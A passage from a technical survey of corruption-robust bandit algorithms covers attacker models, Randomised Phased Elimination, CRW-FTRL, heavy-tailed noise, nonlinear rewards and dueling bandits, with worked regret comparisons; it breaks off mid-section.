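With Markovian contexts, recent rewards carry information about the current action set, which biases the expected reward. Buyukkalayci and colleagues therefore pass each reward to the fixed-action algorithm only after a delay of τ rounds. By then, the current context is almost independent of the one in which the learner earned the reward. If the chain's distance from its long-run distribution shrinks by a factor ρ per round, a delay of order log T/(1 − ρ) makes the remaining bias negligible. With T = 1,000,000 and ρ = 0.8, the approximate value in their vehicle-tracking data, the delay is about 70 rounds. It adds regret of order √(τT), or about 8,400, which is comparable to d√T = 10,000 at d = 10.

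If the long-run distribution of contexts is unknown, the learner estimates g from the action sets seen so far and updates the estimate in epochs of doubling length. The leading term of the regret is then multiplied by 1/√(1 − ρ), which is about 2.2 at ρ = 0.8.

With an unknown corruption budget and a weak adversary, both versions of the reduction have regret of order

d√T + d^(3/2) C∞,

treating ρ as a constant. The exponent 3/2 is the same as in the bound for Robust Phased Elimination. Buyukkalayci and colleagues compare this with the d^4.5 √T + d⁴C∞ of COBE with VOFUL, and the improvement is large. But COBE with CW-OFUL has a corruption term of only dC∞, which is 1,000 instead of about 3,160 at d = 10 and C∞ = 100, and it works for any sequence of contexts. For corrupted rewards, the reduction therefore gives no better rate in d, T and C∞ than He and colleagues had already obtained.

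## Randomised algorithms and attackers who must commit first

Against a weak adversary, which must choose its corruptions before the learner draws an action, CW-OFUL's regret bound has a corruption term of dC∞. The best lower bound for this case is of order √d C∞, so until 2024 nobody knew whether a learner could do better. Liu and colleagues proved that it can if the action set is fixed and the learner chooses at random. For d = 10 and C∞ = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, their algorithm lowers the corruption term from 1,000 to 316.

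### Two descriptions of one attacker

The analysis starts from an equivalence between when an attack happens and how we count it. The history is fixed just before the learner draws an action, so a strong adversary's plan for reacting to that action amounts to a list of changes, one for each possible action, that it could write down before the draw.

We can therefore assume that in each round every attacker commits to a list of corruptions, one for each action, before the learner draws its action. C adds up the sizes of the corruptions on the actions drawn, and C∞ adds up the size of the largest corruption on each list. Randomness makes it harder for both kinds of attacker to target the action the learner will draw, but only the weak adversary, whose budget is measured by C∞, uses up budget on corruptions of actions that aren't drawn.

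The argument treats corruption as a change in the expected reward, so it does not strictly cover the attacker of Bogunovic and colleagues, who also sees the noise. This makes little difference to bounds in terms of C, because they are derived by limiting the effect of each corrupted reward, however the attacker chose it.

### Drawing every action from the design

Randomised Phased Elimination has the same outline as Robust Phased Elimination and differs mainly in how it uses the optimal design for each epoch. Robust Phased Elimination turns the design's weights into a schedule, so an action with weight 0.1 gets 100 plays out of 1,000. The randomised version draws an action in every round, using the weights as probabilities.

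After an epoch of m rounds, the estimate is

θ̂ = (mΓ)⁻¹ Σₜ aₜyₜ, with Γ = Σₐ ζ(a) aaᵀ,

where ζ(a) is the weight of action a. The learner keeps an action if its estimated reward is within

8√( d log(kT/δ)/m ) + 2Z/m

of the highest. The allowance Z is either dC or √d C∞, and the resulting regret is of order d√T + Z log T, up to logarithms in the first term.

Suppose the actions are the ten coordinate vectors, with equal weights, an epoch of 1,000 rounds and C∞ = 100. The attacker wants to make the first action look bad. If the learner follows a fixed schedule, the attacker knows which 100 rounds will use this action and can plan to lower its reward by 1 in each, so the action's estimated reward falls by 1. If the learner draws actions at random, the attacker can still plan to lower the first action's reward by 1 in 100 rounds, but the learner plays that action in only about ten of them,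 so the estimate falls by about 0.1.

The general calculation averages over the draw. Let cₜ(a) be the planned change for action a in round t. The average shift in the estimated reward of an action b is at most

(1/m) Σₐ ζ(a) |cₜ(a)| |bᵀΓ⁻¹a| ≤ (1/m) maxₐ|cₜ(a)| · √( Σₐ ζ(a)(bᵀΓ⁻¹a)² ) = (1/m) maxₐ|cₜ(a)| · √(bᵀΓ⁻¹b).

The inequality holds because an average never exceeds the root mean square, and the equality follows from the definition of Γ. An optimal design keeps bᵀΓ⁻¹b at or below d, so the shifts from all rounds add up to at most √d C∞/m on average. A single corrupted reward can still move the estimate by d/m if the random draw favours the attacker. A concentration inequality shows that these deviations from the average add no more than the order of the noise term, which the threshold already includes.

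In the example, the lies had less effect than √d allows because lies about the other nine actions do not affect the first. When actions overlap, lies about one action also affect others, and C∞ counts only the largest entry in each list. Suppose the actions are the 1,024 vectors whose ten coordinates are all ±1/√10, with equal weights. To promote b, the attacker plans to raise the reward of every action that points towards b and lower the reward of every action that points away from it. The average shift is then 2.46/m per unit of C∞, not far from the limit of √10/m ≈ 3.16/m. A strong adversary can wait for the learner to draw b or −b, which happens in one round out of 512, and gets the full 10/m per unit of C.

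The attack determines which of the two allowances is smaller. In the two-action example with C = 100 and C∞ = 5,000, dC is 200 and √d C∞ is about 7,100. The learner must choose Z in advance, so it needs an upper bound on one of the two budgets, although COBE can remove this requirement for C∞.

With 20 actions, δ = 0.01 and the constants from the published proof, the regret bound over a million rounds is about 725,000 at C∞ = 100, close to the 780,000 for CW-OFUL. Corruption accounts for only about 10,000 of the 725,000, so random draws clearly help only when C∞ is much larger.

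### Why a deterministic learner cannot do this

Liu and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that every deterministic algorithm has regret of at least order d√T + dC∞ on some problem. They reuse the lower bound of Bogunovic and colleagues, in which the attacker hides the only good action by lowering its reward from 1 to 0 whenever the learner plays it. An attacker who knows a deterministic algorithm can compute its next action from the history, and so can commit to changing the reward of that action alone. C and C∞ are then equal, so regret of order dC is also of order dC∞.

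With ten actions and a budget of 100, a deterministic learner loses at least 401 for some positions of the good action. A learner that draws uniformly at random until it sees a reward of 1 loses much less. The attacker must commit to corrupting the good action's reward in every round, because the learner might draw that action in any round, so a C∞ budget of 100 runs out after 100 rounds. The learner has lost about 90 by then and needs only about ten more draws to find the good action.

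CW-OFUL is deterministic, so Proposition 1 applies to it, and no sharper analysis than the one by He and colleagues could lower its corruption term from dC∞ to √d C∞. The proposition also covers Robust Phased Elimination if the learner goes through its schedule in a fixed order. Shuffling the schedule would hide most of the order, but an attacker who counts the plays could still predict the last few in each epoch. If the learner instead draws each action independently, counting the plays in an epoch doesn't help the attacker predict the remaining ones.

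Algorithms that draw actions at random from a design need a fixed action set, whereas CW-OFUL also handles action sets that change. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the right corruption term is √d C∞ or dC∞ when an adversary may choose the changing sets.

Independent random contexts should be easier to handle. Running Randomised Phased Elimination inside the reduction by Hanna and colleagues should lower its corruption term from the d^(3/2) C∞ that Buyukkalayci and colleagues state to √d C∞, at least if the learner knows the context distribution. The averaging argument still works because the largest corruption the attacker plans in a round limits the damage, whichever candidate vector the learner draws.

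### A few large lies or many small ones

Researchers have also used measures that depend on how the attacker spreads its budget. The table compares four of them for two attacks over a million rounds. Both attacks change the rewards of all actions by the same amount, so C and C∞ are equal.

| Measure | Definition | 1,000 rounds changed by 1 | Every round changed by 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Σₜ \|cₜ(aₜ)\| | 1,000 | 1,000 |
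| C∞ | Σₜ maxₐ \|cₜ(a)\| | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| C_sq | √( T Σₜ cₜ(aₜ)² ) | 31,600 | 1,000 |
| C_ms | T times the largest change in any round | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

C_sq is never smaller than C, and it equals C only if the changes are all the same size. Liu and colleagues show that a deterministic algorithm by Takemura and colleagues, designed for misspecified contextual bandits, has a corruption term of order √d C_sq. For d = 10, this term is 3,160 for the evenly spread attack and 100,000 for the concentrated one, compared with CW-OFUL's dC = 10,000. Randomised Phased Elimination has a corruption term of 3,160 for both attacks, as long as the attacker must commit first.

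He et al. asked whether CW-OFUL itself could achieve the better rate for both kinds of attack. Proposition 1 doesn't settle this question, because a small constant error is a much more restricted attack than the one in its proof, and some deterministic algorithms already achieve the better rate against such an error.

### Models that are slightly wrong everywhere

If a linear model's error is at most ε for every action, Randomised Phased Elimination has a corruption term of √d εT, compared with dεT for CW-OFUL. The √d εT term is of the same order as the bound that Lattimore and colleagues proved for misspecified models. They also showed why the √d factor appears, using a construction based on an argument by Du and colleagues.

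When the dimension d is large, a very large number k of unit vectors can be nearly perpendicular to one another, with pairwise inner products of at most √(8 log k/(d − 1)). Let these vectors be the actions, and let θ point along one of them, b, scaled so that every other action has a linear reward of at most ε in absolute value. The permitted error can cancel these small rewards exactly, so all actions except b give a reward of 0, and the learner finds out nothing about b until it plays b. Until then, it misses a reward of ε√((d − 1)/(8 log k)) per round.

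*Parallelizing Contextual Bandits* (2021) turns this into an explicit lower bound. If there are more than T actions, regret is at least

(εT/4) · √( (d − 1)/(8 log k) ).

The learner can avoid a long search by settling for a slightly worse action. When d = 1,000, the results of Lattimore and colleagues imply that finding an action within 3ε of the best can take more than 500,000 trials, even without noise. Finding one within about 91ε takes fewer than 8,000, whatever the number of actions.

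This construction also gives the lower bound √d C∞ for weak adversaries. It requires d to be larger than about 8 log k, which is 110 for a million actions, so it does not show that the factor √d is necessary in the running example, where d = 10. The rate is optimal in how it grows with d, up to logarithmic factors.

### Errors that grow with an action's gap

A model may be accurate for good actions and poor for bad ones, for example because a shop has studied its best-selling products more closely than the rest. Let f(a) be the true expected reward of action a and Δ(a) the amount by which it falls short of the best. The assumption, which Liu, Yin and Wang introduced in 2023, is that some θ satisfies

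|f(a) − ⟨θ, a⟩| ≤ ρ Δ(a) for every action a.

With ρ = 0.1, the model's error can be as large as 0.05 for an action that is 0.5 worse than the best one, but it must be zero for the best action.

Liu and colleagues reduce this problem to corruption. The errors act like lies about the actions that the learner plays, so their total is C = Σₜ ρΔ(aₜ) = ρR at most, where R is the regret. Suppose a robust algorithm has regret of at most A√T + BC. Ignoring the small difference between regret on f and on the linear model,

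R ≤ A√T + BρR,

and if Bρ is at most 1/4, R is at most (4/3)A√T. The errors then change the regret only by a constant factor.

This short version has a gap. A robust algorithm needs a corruption budget before it starts, but here the corruption depends on the algorithm's regret. The full proof uses a budget slightly larger than ρ times the regret bound for that same budget. Suppose the errors first exceeded the budget in some round. The budget was still valid in the round before, so the regret bound applied, and the errors were too small for one more round to push them over the budget. This is a contradiction, so the errors never exceed the budget. The argument uses the regret bound in the middle of a run, so the bound must hold after every round.

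A bound in terms of C∞ would not work here. In each round, some bad action has the largest error, and C∞ counts that error even if the learner doesn't play the action. C∞ therefore grows in proportion to T, whereas C is small only because the learner stops playing bad actions.

For Randomised Phased Elimination, B is of order d log T, so the reduction allows ρ up to order 1/(d log T). A specialised algorithm in the same paper raises this limit to order 1/√d. It too discards actions in epochs, and the largest gap among the remaining actions halves each epoch. The model's errors on those actions halve too, so the algorithm doesn't need a fixed allowance for corruption. It can also use a fixed schedule instead of random draws, because these errors don't depend on what the learner is about to do.

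The proof of this result requires ρ ≤ 1/(64√d), or about 0.005 at d = 10. But regret can be linear in T if ρ is at least √(8 log(3T)/(d − 1)), which disproves a conjecture by Liu, Yin and Wang that a constant ρ would be small enough. For a million rounds, this second threshold is below 1 only if d exceeds about 120, so the two results leave a wide range of ρ undecided in small dimensions.

The reduction also applies to linear Markov decision processes, where it gave the first regret bound under this kind of misspecification. With H steps per episode, ρ can be of order 1/(dH).

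### When the reward vector itself changes

In an *adversarial* linear bandit, an adversary replaces the fixed θ with a new vector θₜ in every round, and regret compares the learner with the single action that would have been best over the whole run. The rewards may also be corrupted. We cannot treat this corruption as part of θₜ, because it may depend on the action the learner draws, need not be linear in the action, and is not counted in the regret.

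Elimination is too risky here because an action that gives low rewards now may turn out best later. The learner instead keeps at least a small probability on every action and estimates all rewards of a round from the one it sees. For unrelated actions, it divides the observed reward by the probability p of the action it drew, as EXP3 does, and estimates 0 for every other action, so each estimate is correct on average.

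A strong adversary can exploit this division. Suppose the learner draws a certain action with probability 0.001, or about 1,000 times in a million rounds, and the attacker lowers its reward by 1 on 100 of those occasions. Each corruption is divided by 0.001, so it lowers the action's estimated total by 1,000, and a budget of C = 100 lowers it by 100,000. That is enough to hide an advantage of 0.1 per round over the entire run. A weak adversary with C∞ = 100 could plan the same corruption for 100 rounds, but the learner would draw the action in only 0.1 of them on average, so the estimated total would fall by an average of 100.

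Liu and colleagues gave the first additive bounds for this problem. Against a weak adversary, their regret is of order d√T + √d C∞, the same as for a fixed θ. The algorithm adds an exploration bonus based on the greatest uncertainty each direction has had so far, which offsets the bias from the corruption. Against a strong adversary, they avoid large weights by rejecting draws that are too unusual. This requires working in a space with about d² dimensions, and the regret rises to √(d³T) + dC. They left open whether d√T + dC is possible.

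### Radii in place of inverse probabilities

Di and Gu answered this question in October 2026 with the algorithm CRW-FTRL. The core of the algorithm and the main proof strategy came from the language models Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5. Di and Gu posed the problem, guided the work and audited the proofs.

Let xᵢ be the vector of action i after a fixed change of coordinates, and pᵢ its current probability. In the usual estimator for linear rewards, a lie c told when the learner draws action j shifts the estimate for action i by c · xᵢᵀG⁻¹xⱼ, where G = Σₗ pₗxₗxₗᵀ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this shift is at most

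|c| · √(xᵢᵀG⁻¹xᵢ) · √(xⱼᵀG⁻¹xⱼ).

The last factor can be as large as 1/√pⱼ, so a corrupted reward for a rarely drawn action can distort the estimates of many related actions, including ones the learner draws often.

CRW-FTRL gives each action a *radius* rᵢ of at least 1, which never decreases. It replaces the weight xᵢᵀG⁻¹xⱼ by

xᵢᵀG⁻¹xⱼ / rⱼ, with G = Σₗ (pₗ/rₗ) xₗxₗᵀ.

The new matrix G keeps the estimates correct on average when there is no corruption. The algorithm chooses radii large enough that xᵢᵀG⁻¹xᵢ ≤ rᵢ² for every action i. In the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, the factor for the drawn action j is then at most rⱼ, so dividing by rⱼ leaves at most 1. Corrupting the reward by c therefore shifts the estimate for action i by at most |c|rᵢ, whichever action the learner drew.

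A further correction makes the average of the learner's estimates, weighted by its action probabilities, match the observed reward apart from a small variance bonus, so any corruption in the reward enters this average with weight 1. With the correction, corruption can shift the estimate for a single action by up to 3|c|rᵢ, a higher limit than without it.

A rarely drawn action still has a large radius. For unrelated actions, if we ignore the change of coordinates and the correction, the new weight is still 1/p, and the radius must be at least 1/p. The attacker in the example can still lower the estimated total by 1,000 with each lie. But since radii never decrease, the total damage to action i is at most 3C times its final radius, and the algorithm adds a bonus to compensate.

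CRW-FTRL uses *follow the regularised leader* (FTRL), which chooses the probabilities to maximise total estimated reward minus a penalty. Its penalty contains the term −α Σᵢ rᵢpᵢ, which gives a bonus to actions with large radii. With α = 3C plus an allowance for noise, this bonus cancels the largest possible damage to any action, including the best one.

The bonus would be too expensive if the learner had to pay for every increase in a radius in full. It pays only in proportion to the action's probability. Suppose that an action's probability falls gradually from 0.01 to 0.001 and that its radius stays at 1/p. The radius grows by 900, but each small increase counts with weight p = 1/r, so the total is

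∫ dr/r from 100 to 1,000 = log 10 ≈ 2.3.

In general, these terms add up to order d log(dT), regardless of the number of actions. Multiplying their sum by α gives a corruption term of order dC, up to logarithmic factors.

For k actions, regret is therefore of order √(dT log k) + dC with high probability. For general action sets, the learner can use a fine grid of actions, which gives regret of order d√T + dC and matches the lower bounds up to logarithmic factors. The table shows the bounds when θₜ changes over time, with T = 1,000,000, d = 10 and C = C∞ = 100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

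| Algorithm | Adversary | Regret | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, with exploration bonus | weak | d√T + √d C∞ | 10,300 |
| Liu and colleagues, with restricted draws | strong | √(d³T) + dC | 32,600 |
| Liu and colleagues, polynomial time | strong | d³√T + d^(5/2) C | 1,030,000 |
| CRW-FTRL on a grid | strong | d√T + dC | 11,000 |

The constants are large here too. With only 20 actions and δ = 0.01, the full bound for CRW-FTRL is about 1.93 million, just below the maximum possible regret of 2 million. Corruption accounts for about 110,000 of the bound.

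The algorithm has to know C, and it is hard to run. In every round it must solve jointly for the probabilities and the radii, and nobody has given an efficient method with a guarantee for doing so, even for a small set of actions. On a general action set, the grid adds a much larger obstacle because it can contain about 10⁶³ points in ten dimensions over a million rounds. The polynomial-time algorithm of Liu and colleagues avoids the grid, but its bound is nearly a hundred times larger in this setting.

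## Uncertainty weighting with heavy-tailed noise, nonlinear rewards and comparisons

CW-OFUL's guarantee assumes noise with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, expected rewards that are linear in the action, and a numerical reward after every round. Later algorithms relax these assumptions but keep the form of its weight, min{1, α/u}, where u is the uncertainty of the action. If the learner knows the corruption budget C, the corruption terms in these algorithms' guarantees also remain linear in C.

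### Clipping extreme rewards

Noise is heavy-tailed if very large values are much more common than under a normal distribution, as they often are in financial data. CW-OFUL does not protect against such values, because its weights depend only on the actions. If an action has full weight and an uncertainty of 0.05, a reward that is off by 500 shifts the estimate by 25 in the norm of the ellipsoid, more than the radius of 19 in the running setting.

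The usual remedy is the *Huber loss*. Ordinary regression minimises the sum of x²/2 over past rewards, where x is the prediction error. The Huber loss replaces x²/2 by

f(x) = x²/2 if |x| ≤ τ, and τ|x| − τ²/2 otherwise.

The slope of the Huber loss determines how much an observation influences the estimate. For an error of size x, the slope equals x up to the threshold τ and stays at τ beyond it, so with τ = 3 an error of 500 has no more influence than an error of 3.

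Clipping can't replace the weights, because an attacker can keep every corruption below the threshold. In the one-dimensional example where every widened ellipsoid fails, each corruption has size 2, so a threshold of 3 would clip none of them.

A low threshold also causes bias. A Pareto distribution with shape 1.5 and minimum 1 has a mean of 3. Only about one value in 164 exceeds 30, but replacing those values with 30 lowers the mean to about 2.6. Raising the threshold to 3,000 reduces this bias to 0.04. A learner facing such noise should therefore raise its threshold as it collects more data.

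### GAdaOFUL refits all past rewards

Yu, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Corruption-Robust Variance-aware Algorithms for Generalized Linear Bandits under Heavy-tailed Rewards*, combine clipping with uncertainty weights. Their algorithm, GAdaOFUL, builds on a method for uncorrupted rewards from *Variance-aware robust reinforcement learning with linear function approximation under heavy-tailed rewards* (2023). For linear rewards, it estimates θ in each round by minimising

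Σₛ φₛ( (yₛ − ⟨θ, aₛ⟩)/σₛ ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²,

where φₛ is a smooth version of the Huber loss with its own threshold for each observation.

Dividing an error by the scale σₛ weights its square by 1/σₛ². The scale is at least as large as a bound on the standard deviation of the noise, and it also has a part that depends on corruption, which Tani and Futami note is of order √(Cu)/d^(1/4). When this part is the largest, the weight 1/σₛ² is of order √d/(Cu), which is CW-OFUL's weight α/u with α = √d/C.

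If νₜ bounds the standard deviation of the noise in round t, regret is at most of order

d√(Σₜ νₜ²) + d · max{1, C}.

If νₜ = 1 in every round, this is the bound for CW-OFUL. If νₜ = 0.1 instead, the first term falls from 10,000 to 1,000 in the running setting.

GAdaOFUL is limited to noise with finite variance, which excludes the Pareto distribution above. It also has to refit its estimate to all past data in every round. Huber regression has no closed formula, because which errors exceed the threshold depends on the estimate itself. Tani and Futami put the computation in round t at order t log T. Over a million rounds, this means about 5 × 10¹¹ visits to past observations, even without the logarithm.

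### CR-Hvt-UCB makes one update per round

Tani and Futami remove both limitations with an algorithm called CR-Hvt-UCB. They assume only that, for some ε between 0 and 1,

E|noise|^(1+ε) ≤ ν^(1+ε).

At ε = 1 the condition requires finite variance, and smaller values of ε allow heavier tails. The centred Pareto example satisfies it for every ε below 0.5.

Two earlier algorithms worked under this assumption without corruption. *Tackling Heavy-Tailed Rewards in Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2023) refits a Huber regression in every round, and *Heavy-Tailed Linear Bandits* (2025) replaces the refit with a single update. CR-Hvt-UCB adds a corruption weight to the second method and reduces to it when C = 0. After the usual optimistic choice, it proceeds as follows in round t:

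1. It computes the scale σₜ = max{ νₜ, 1/√T, bₜuₜ, √(Cuₜ)/D^(1/4) }, where uₜ is the uncertainty of the action it has just played and D is d times a logarithm.
2. It divides the prediction error by the scale, zₜ = (yₜ − ⟨θ̂ₜ, aₜ⟩)/σₜ, and clips the result so that it lies between −τₜ and τₜ.
3. It adds aₜaₜᵀ/(8σₜ²) to the data matrix.
4. It moves the estimate by V⁻¹aₜ/σₜ times the clipped error, where V is the new data matrix. If the estimate is now longer than the known bound on θ, the algorithm projects it back.

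The last step is an *online mirror descent* update, which follows the slope of the newest loss instead of minimising the sum of all losses again. The projection takes on the order of d³ operations and the rest of the update on the order of d², regardless of how many rounds have passed. However, CR-Hvt-UCB sets how far to clip each reward only once and cannot revise it later, whereas GAdaOFUL can stop treating an early reward as extreme once its estimate improves.

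The fourth entry of the scale carries the corruption weight. A lie of size c changes the clipped error by at most |c|/σₜ, so the estimate moves by at most

|c| uₜ/σₜ² ≤ |c| √D/C

in the norm of the ellipsoid. All lies together contribute at most √D, about as much as CW-OFUL allows. The third entry, whose factor bₜ grows with the confidence radius, keeps the learner's own estimation error below half the threshold. Without it, the algorithm might clip an honest and informative reward merely because its estimate was still poor.

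The threshold has a less obvious formula,

τₜ = τ₀ · (√(1 + wₜ²)/wₜ) · t^p, with wₜ = uₜ/(√8 σₜ) and p = (1 − ε)/(2(1 + ε)).

The threshold limits how far any single reward can move the estimate. Substituting it into the update gives a limit of √8 τ₀ t^p, which is the same for every direction. The threshold is high in a well-explored direction because even an extreme reward has little effect on the estimate there. The limit stays constant at ε = 1 and grows with t for smaller ε, and this growth controls the bias from clipping.

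### How heavy tails enlarge the regret bound

With a constant noise bound ν, and with constants and logarithms dropped, the regret of CR-Hvt-UCB is at most of order

dT^(1/(1+ε)) + dT^((1−ε)/(2(1+ε))) · max{1, C}.

Since 1/(1 + ε) equals 1/2 + p, this is T^p times the bound for CW-OFUL. For T = 1,000,000, d = 10 and C = 100, the terms are

| ε | T^p | First term | Corruption term |
|---|---|---|---|
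| 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

Heavier tails therefore increase the corruption term too, because the learner has to accept larger errors. This term stays below the first term as long as C is at most √T. As ε approaches 0, both exponents rise by 1/2 and the bound becomes linear in T.

The first term may not be optimal even without corruption. Tani and Futami cite a lower bound with d^(2ε/(1+ε)) in place of d. At ε = 0.5, that lower bound is about 46,000, while the first term is 100,000.

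The constants are very large. At ε = 1 in the running setting, the lemma's radius is about 56,000, compared with 19 for CW-OFUL. The data matrix is scaled differently, but this changes the comparison only by a small factor. A learner with this radius would choose actions almost entirely by their uncertainty for all million rounds, so the guarantee is not very informative at that horizon.

If C or ν is unknown, the learner can use an upper bound in its place, and the regret bound then depends on that upper bound. The preprint's abstract describes the algorithm as needing no prior knowledge of either quantity. The abstract of the published version by Tani and Futami is more accurate and mentions the upper bounds. The impossibility result for unknown budgets also applies here, because normal noise is a special case of heavy-tailed noise under this definition.

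### Experiments with heavy-tailed noise

Tani and Futami compared the two algorithms over 5,000 rounds in ten dimensions, with 20 new random unit vectors as actions in each round. The attacker used the sign-reversing Flip-θ attack from the first round, with a budget of either 0 or 100. Results are averages over ten runs.

The first kind of noise followed Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavy tails but a finite variance of 3. Yu and colleagues had used the same noise in simulations that they say show GAdaOFUL is robust. The two algorithms had similar regret at both budgets, but CR-Hvt-UCB ran several orders of magnitude faster.

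The second kind was the Pareto distribution with shape 1.5, for which CR-Hvt-UCB used ε = 0.4. GAdaOFUL's regret grew almost linearly, even without an attacker. CR-Hvt-UCB had sublinear regret at both budgets, although corruption increased it.

The difference in running time follows from the two update rules. The Pareto result is less surprising given that GAdaOFUL needs a bound on the variance and no finite bound holds here.

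Neither test provides much evidence about corruption. A budget of 100 lasts for only about 100 to 200 of the 5,000 rounds, and after that, fresh random actions help any learner recover. The curves also can't have been produced with the theoretical radius, which would be about 30,000 at this horizon for ε = 1, so the experiments presumably used a much smaller one.

### Uncertainty without a data matrix

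For a general nonlinear reward function, there is no vector θ to estimate and no data matrix from which to compute uncertainty. In *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2023) instead assume that the uncorrupted reward function belongs to a known class F, such as a class of neural networks. They write ζ for the total corruption, which corresponds to C.

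The learner fits the function f̂ in F with the smallest weighted squared error on past rewards. Its confidence set consists of the functions that stay close to f̂ on past data, again in weighted squared distance. The uncertainty of a new point z, meaning a context together with an action, is then

u(z) = max over f in the set of |f(z) − f̂(z)| / √( λ + Σₛ wₛ (f(zₛ) − f̂(zₛ))² ).

The numerator measures how much f and f̂ differ at the new point z, and the denominator measures how much they differ on past points. Uncertainty at z is high if some f is close to f̂ on the past points but far from it at z. For linear functions, this gives the familiar √(aᵀV⁻¹a) up to a constant factor.

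Suppose the learner has shown article A 99 times with full weight and has never shown article B. Let λ = 1, and let the confidence set contain two functions besides f̂:

| Function | Differs from f̂ on A by | Differs from f̂ on B by | Ratio for A | Ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| g | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The uncertainty is the larger ratio in each column, so it is just under 0.10 for A and 0.57 for B. The function g disagrees more about B, but it also conflicts with the data on A, so it counts for less. The weight is still min{1, α/u(z)}. With α = 0.1, the next reward from A gets full weight and the first reward from B gets 0.18.

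In place of the dimension d, the regret bound uses the *eluder dimension* of F. This is the length of the longest sequence of points in which each can still surprise the learner: two functions in F nearly agree on all the earlier points and yet clearly differ on the next one. Up to logarithms, it is d for linear functions and d² for quadratic functions of d features. If N is the number of functions needed to approximate every member of F closely, regret is at most of order

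√(T · dim · log N) + ζ · dim,

where dim is the eluder dimension. Ye and colleagues measure regret on the corrupted rewards, but this changes it by at most 2ζ, which the second term absorbs.

For linear functions, log N is also of order d, so the bound becomes d√T + dζ, which matches CW-OFUL's. For quadratic functions of ten features, dim and log N are both of order 100. At T = 1,000,000 and ζ = 100, the √T term is about 100,000 and the corruption term is about 10,000.

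The hardest step in Ye and colleagues' proof is trivial for linear rewards, where CW-OFUL's proof absorbs each weight into the action vector. A general class may not contain scaled versions of its functions, so the same approach does not work. Ye and colleagues instead sort the rounds into groups with similar uncertainty. The weights within a group are nearly equal and roughly cancel, and there are few enough groups to add only a logarithmic factor.

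The algorithm is efficient only if the learner can solve the weighted regression over F and the maximisation in u(z). Both use all past data, and Kim and colleagues list the algorithm's computation per round as proportional to t.

### Decisions with several steps

Ye and colleagues extend the method to Markov decision processes, where each action also influences the next state. An episode has H steps and a total reward of at most 1. The learner estimates long-run values backwards from the last step. At each earlier step it runs a weighted regression whose target is the observed reward plus the estimated value of the next state. Each step has its own weights, computed as above.

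An attacker can now falsify transitions as well as rewards. For each state and action the learner visits, the corruption is the largest change the attack can make to the expected target, over all possible value functions for the next step. Regret over T episodes is then at most of order

√(T · H · dim · log N) + ζ · dim,

where dim adds up the eluder dimensions of all H steps. This was the first additive bound for Markov decision processes with general function classes.

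For linear Markov decision processes, the bound becomes √(TH²d³) + ζHd. With a million episodes, H = d = 10 and ζ = 100, the terms are about 316,000 and 10,000. The first term has an extra factor of √d compared with the bandit bound because the regression targets depend on the learner's earlier estimates, so the concentration inequality must hold for every value function the algorithm might produce.

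Those value functions include the exploration bonus, which comes from an optimisation over all past data, so the set of possible bonuses could be too large for the inequality to be useful. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming a simpler class of bonuses, and Ye and colleagues show how to construct one for certain function classes.

The closest earlier result, from *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, covers a broader range of problems but has a corruption term of order √(Tζ) in the worst case. Ignoring other factors, this is 10,000 at T = 10⁶ and ζ = 100, compared with 100 for the additive term. However, that result holds for an unknown budget against a weak adversary. When the budget is unknown and the adversary is strong, Ye and colleagues use a fixed guess of the budget, as He and colleagues do for CW-OFUL.

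### Rewards that follow a known curve

Many nonlinear problems have a simpler structure. The probability of a click, for instance, may be μ(⟨θ, a⟩) for a known increasing function μ, such as the logistic curve 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The difficulty is that the curve flattens at both ends, where rewards reveal little about θ. Let κ be its smallest slope over the possible values of ⟨θ, a⟩. (Kim and colleagues write κ for the inverse of this slope.)

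For such problems, the bound of Ye and colleagues contains 1/κ in its first term and 1/κ² in its corruption term, and GAdaOFUL's contains 1/κ in both. Kim and colleagues' algorithm, HCW-GLB-OMD, computes uncertainty from a data matrix that also weights each observation in proportion to the slope at the current estimate. This removes 1/κ from the part of the bound that grows with √T. Like CR-Hvt-UCB, the algorithm makes one mirror-descent update per round.

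Suppose ⟨θ, a⟩ ranges from −3 to 3 on the logistic curve, so that 1/κ is about 22. With T = 1,000,000, d = 10, C = 100 and single clicks as rewards, the bounds without constants and logarithms are

| Algorithm | Terms without C | Corruption term |
|---|---|---|
| CR-Eluder-UCB (Ye and colleagues) | 221,000 | 490,000 |
| GAdaOFUL | 221,000 | 22,000 |
| HCW-GLB-OMD | at most 7,200 | 23,000 |

Kim and colleagues also allow the reliability of rewards to vary. A click rate averaged over n impressions has 1/n of the variance of a single click, so the usual inverse-variance weighting would give it n times the weight. But an attacker can falsify an average as easily as a single click. Their rule therefore gives an observation a total weight of min{n, α/u}, so that an apparently precise observation in an unfamiliar direction cannot dominate the estimate.

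### When the learner only sees which option wins

In a *dueling bandit*, the learner picks two actions a and b and sees only which one wins. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) assumes that a wins with probability σ(⟨θ, a − b⟩), where σ is a known increasing function with σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1. The regret in each round is twice the best available reward minus the sum of the rewards of a and b.

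The attacker sees the chosen pair and the true result, then decides whether to flip the result. If a win for action a is coded as 1 and a loss as 0, each flip changes the observation by exactly 1, so the total corruption C is the number of flips. The learner can't recognise a flip from a single result, because the worse action sometimes wins without one.

Their algorithm, RCDB, applies CW-OFUL's method to the difference x = a − b. It estimates θ by weighted maximum likelihood, solving

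λθ + Σₛ wₛ ( σ(⟨θ, xₛ⟩) − oₛ ) xₛ = 0,

where oₛ is the result the learner saw, flipped or not. The weight is wₛ = min{1, α/u(xₛ)}. The data matrix behind u counts each comparison κ times, where κ is again the smallest slope of σ. As with CW-OFUL, all flips together then shift the estimate by at most αC.

The choice rule needs more than a change of notation. RCDB picks the pair that maximises

⟨θ̂, a + b⟩ + β u(a − b).

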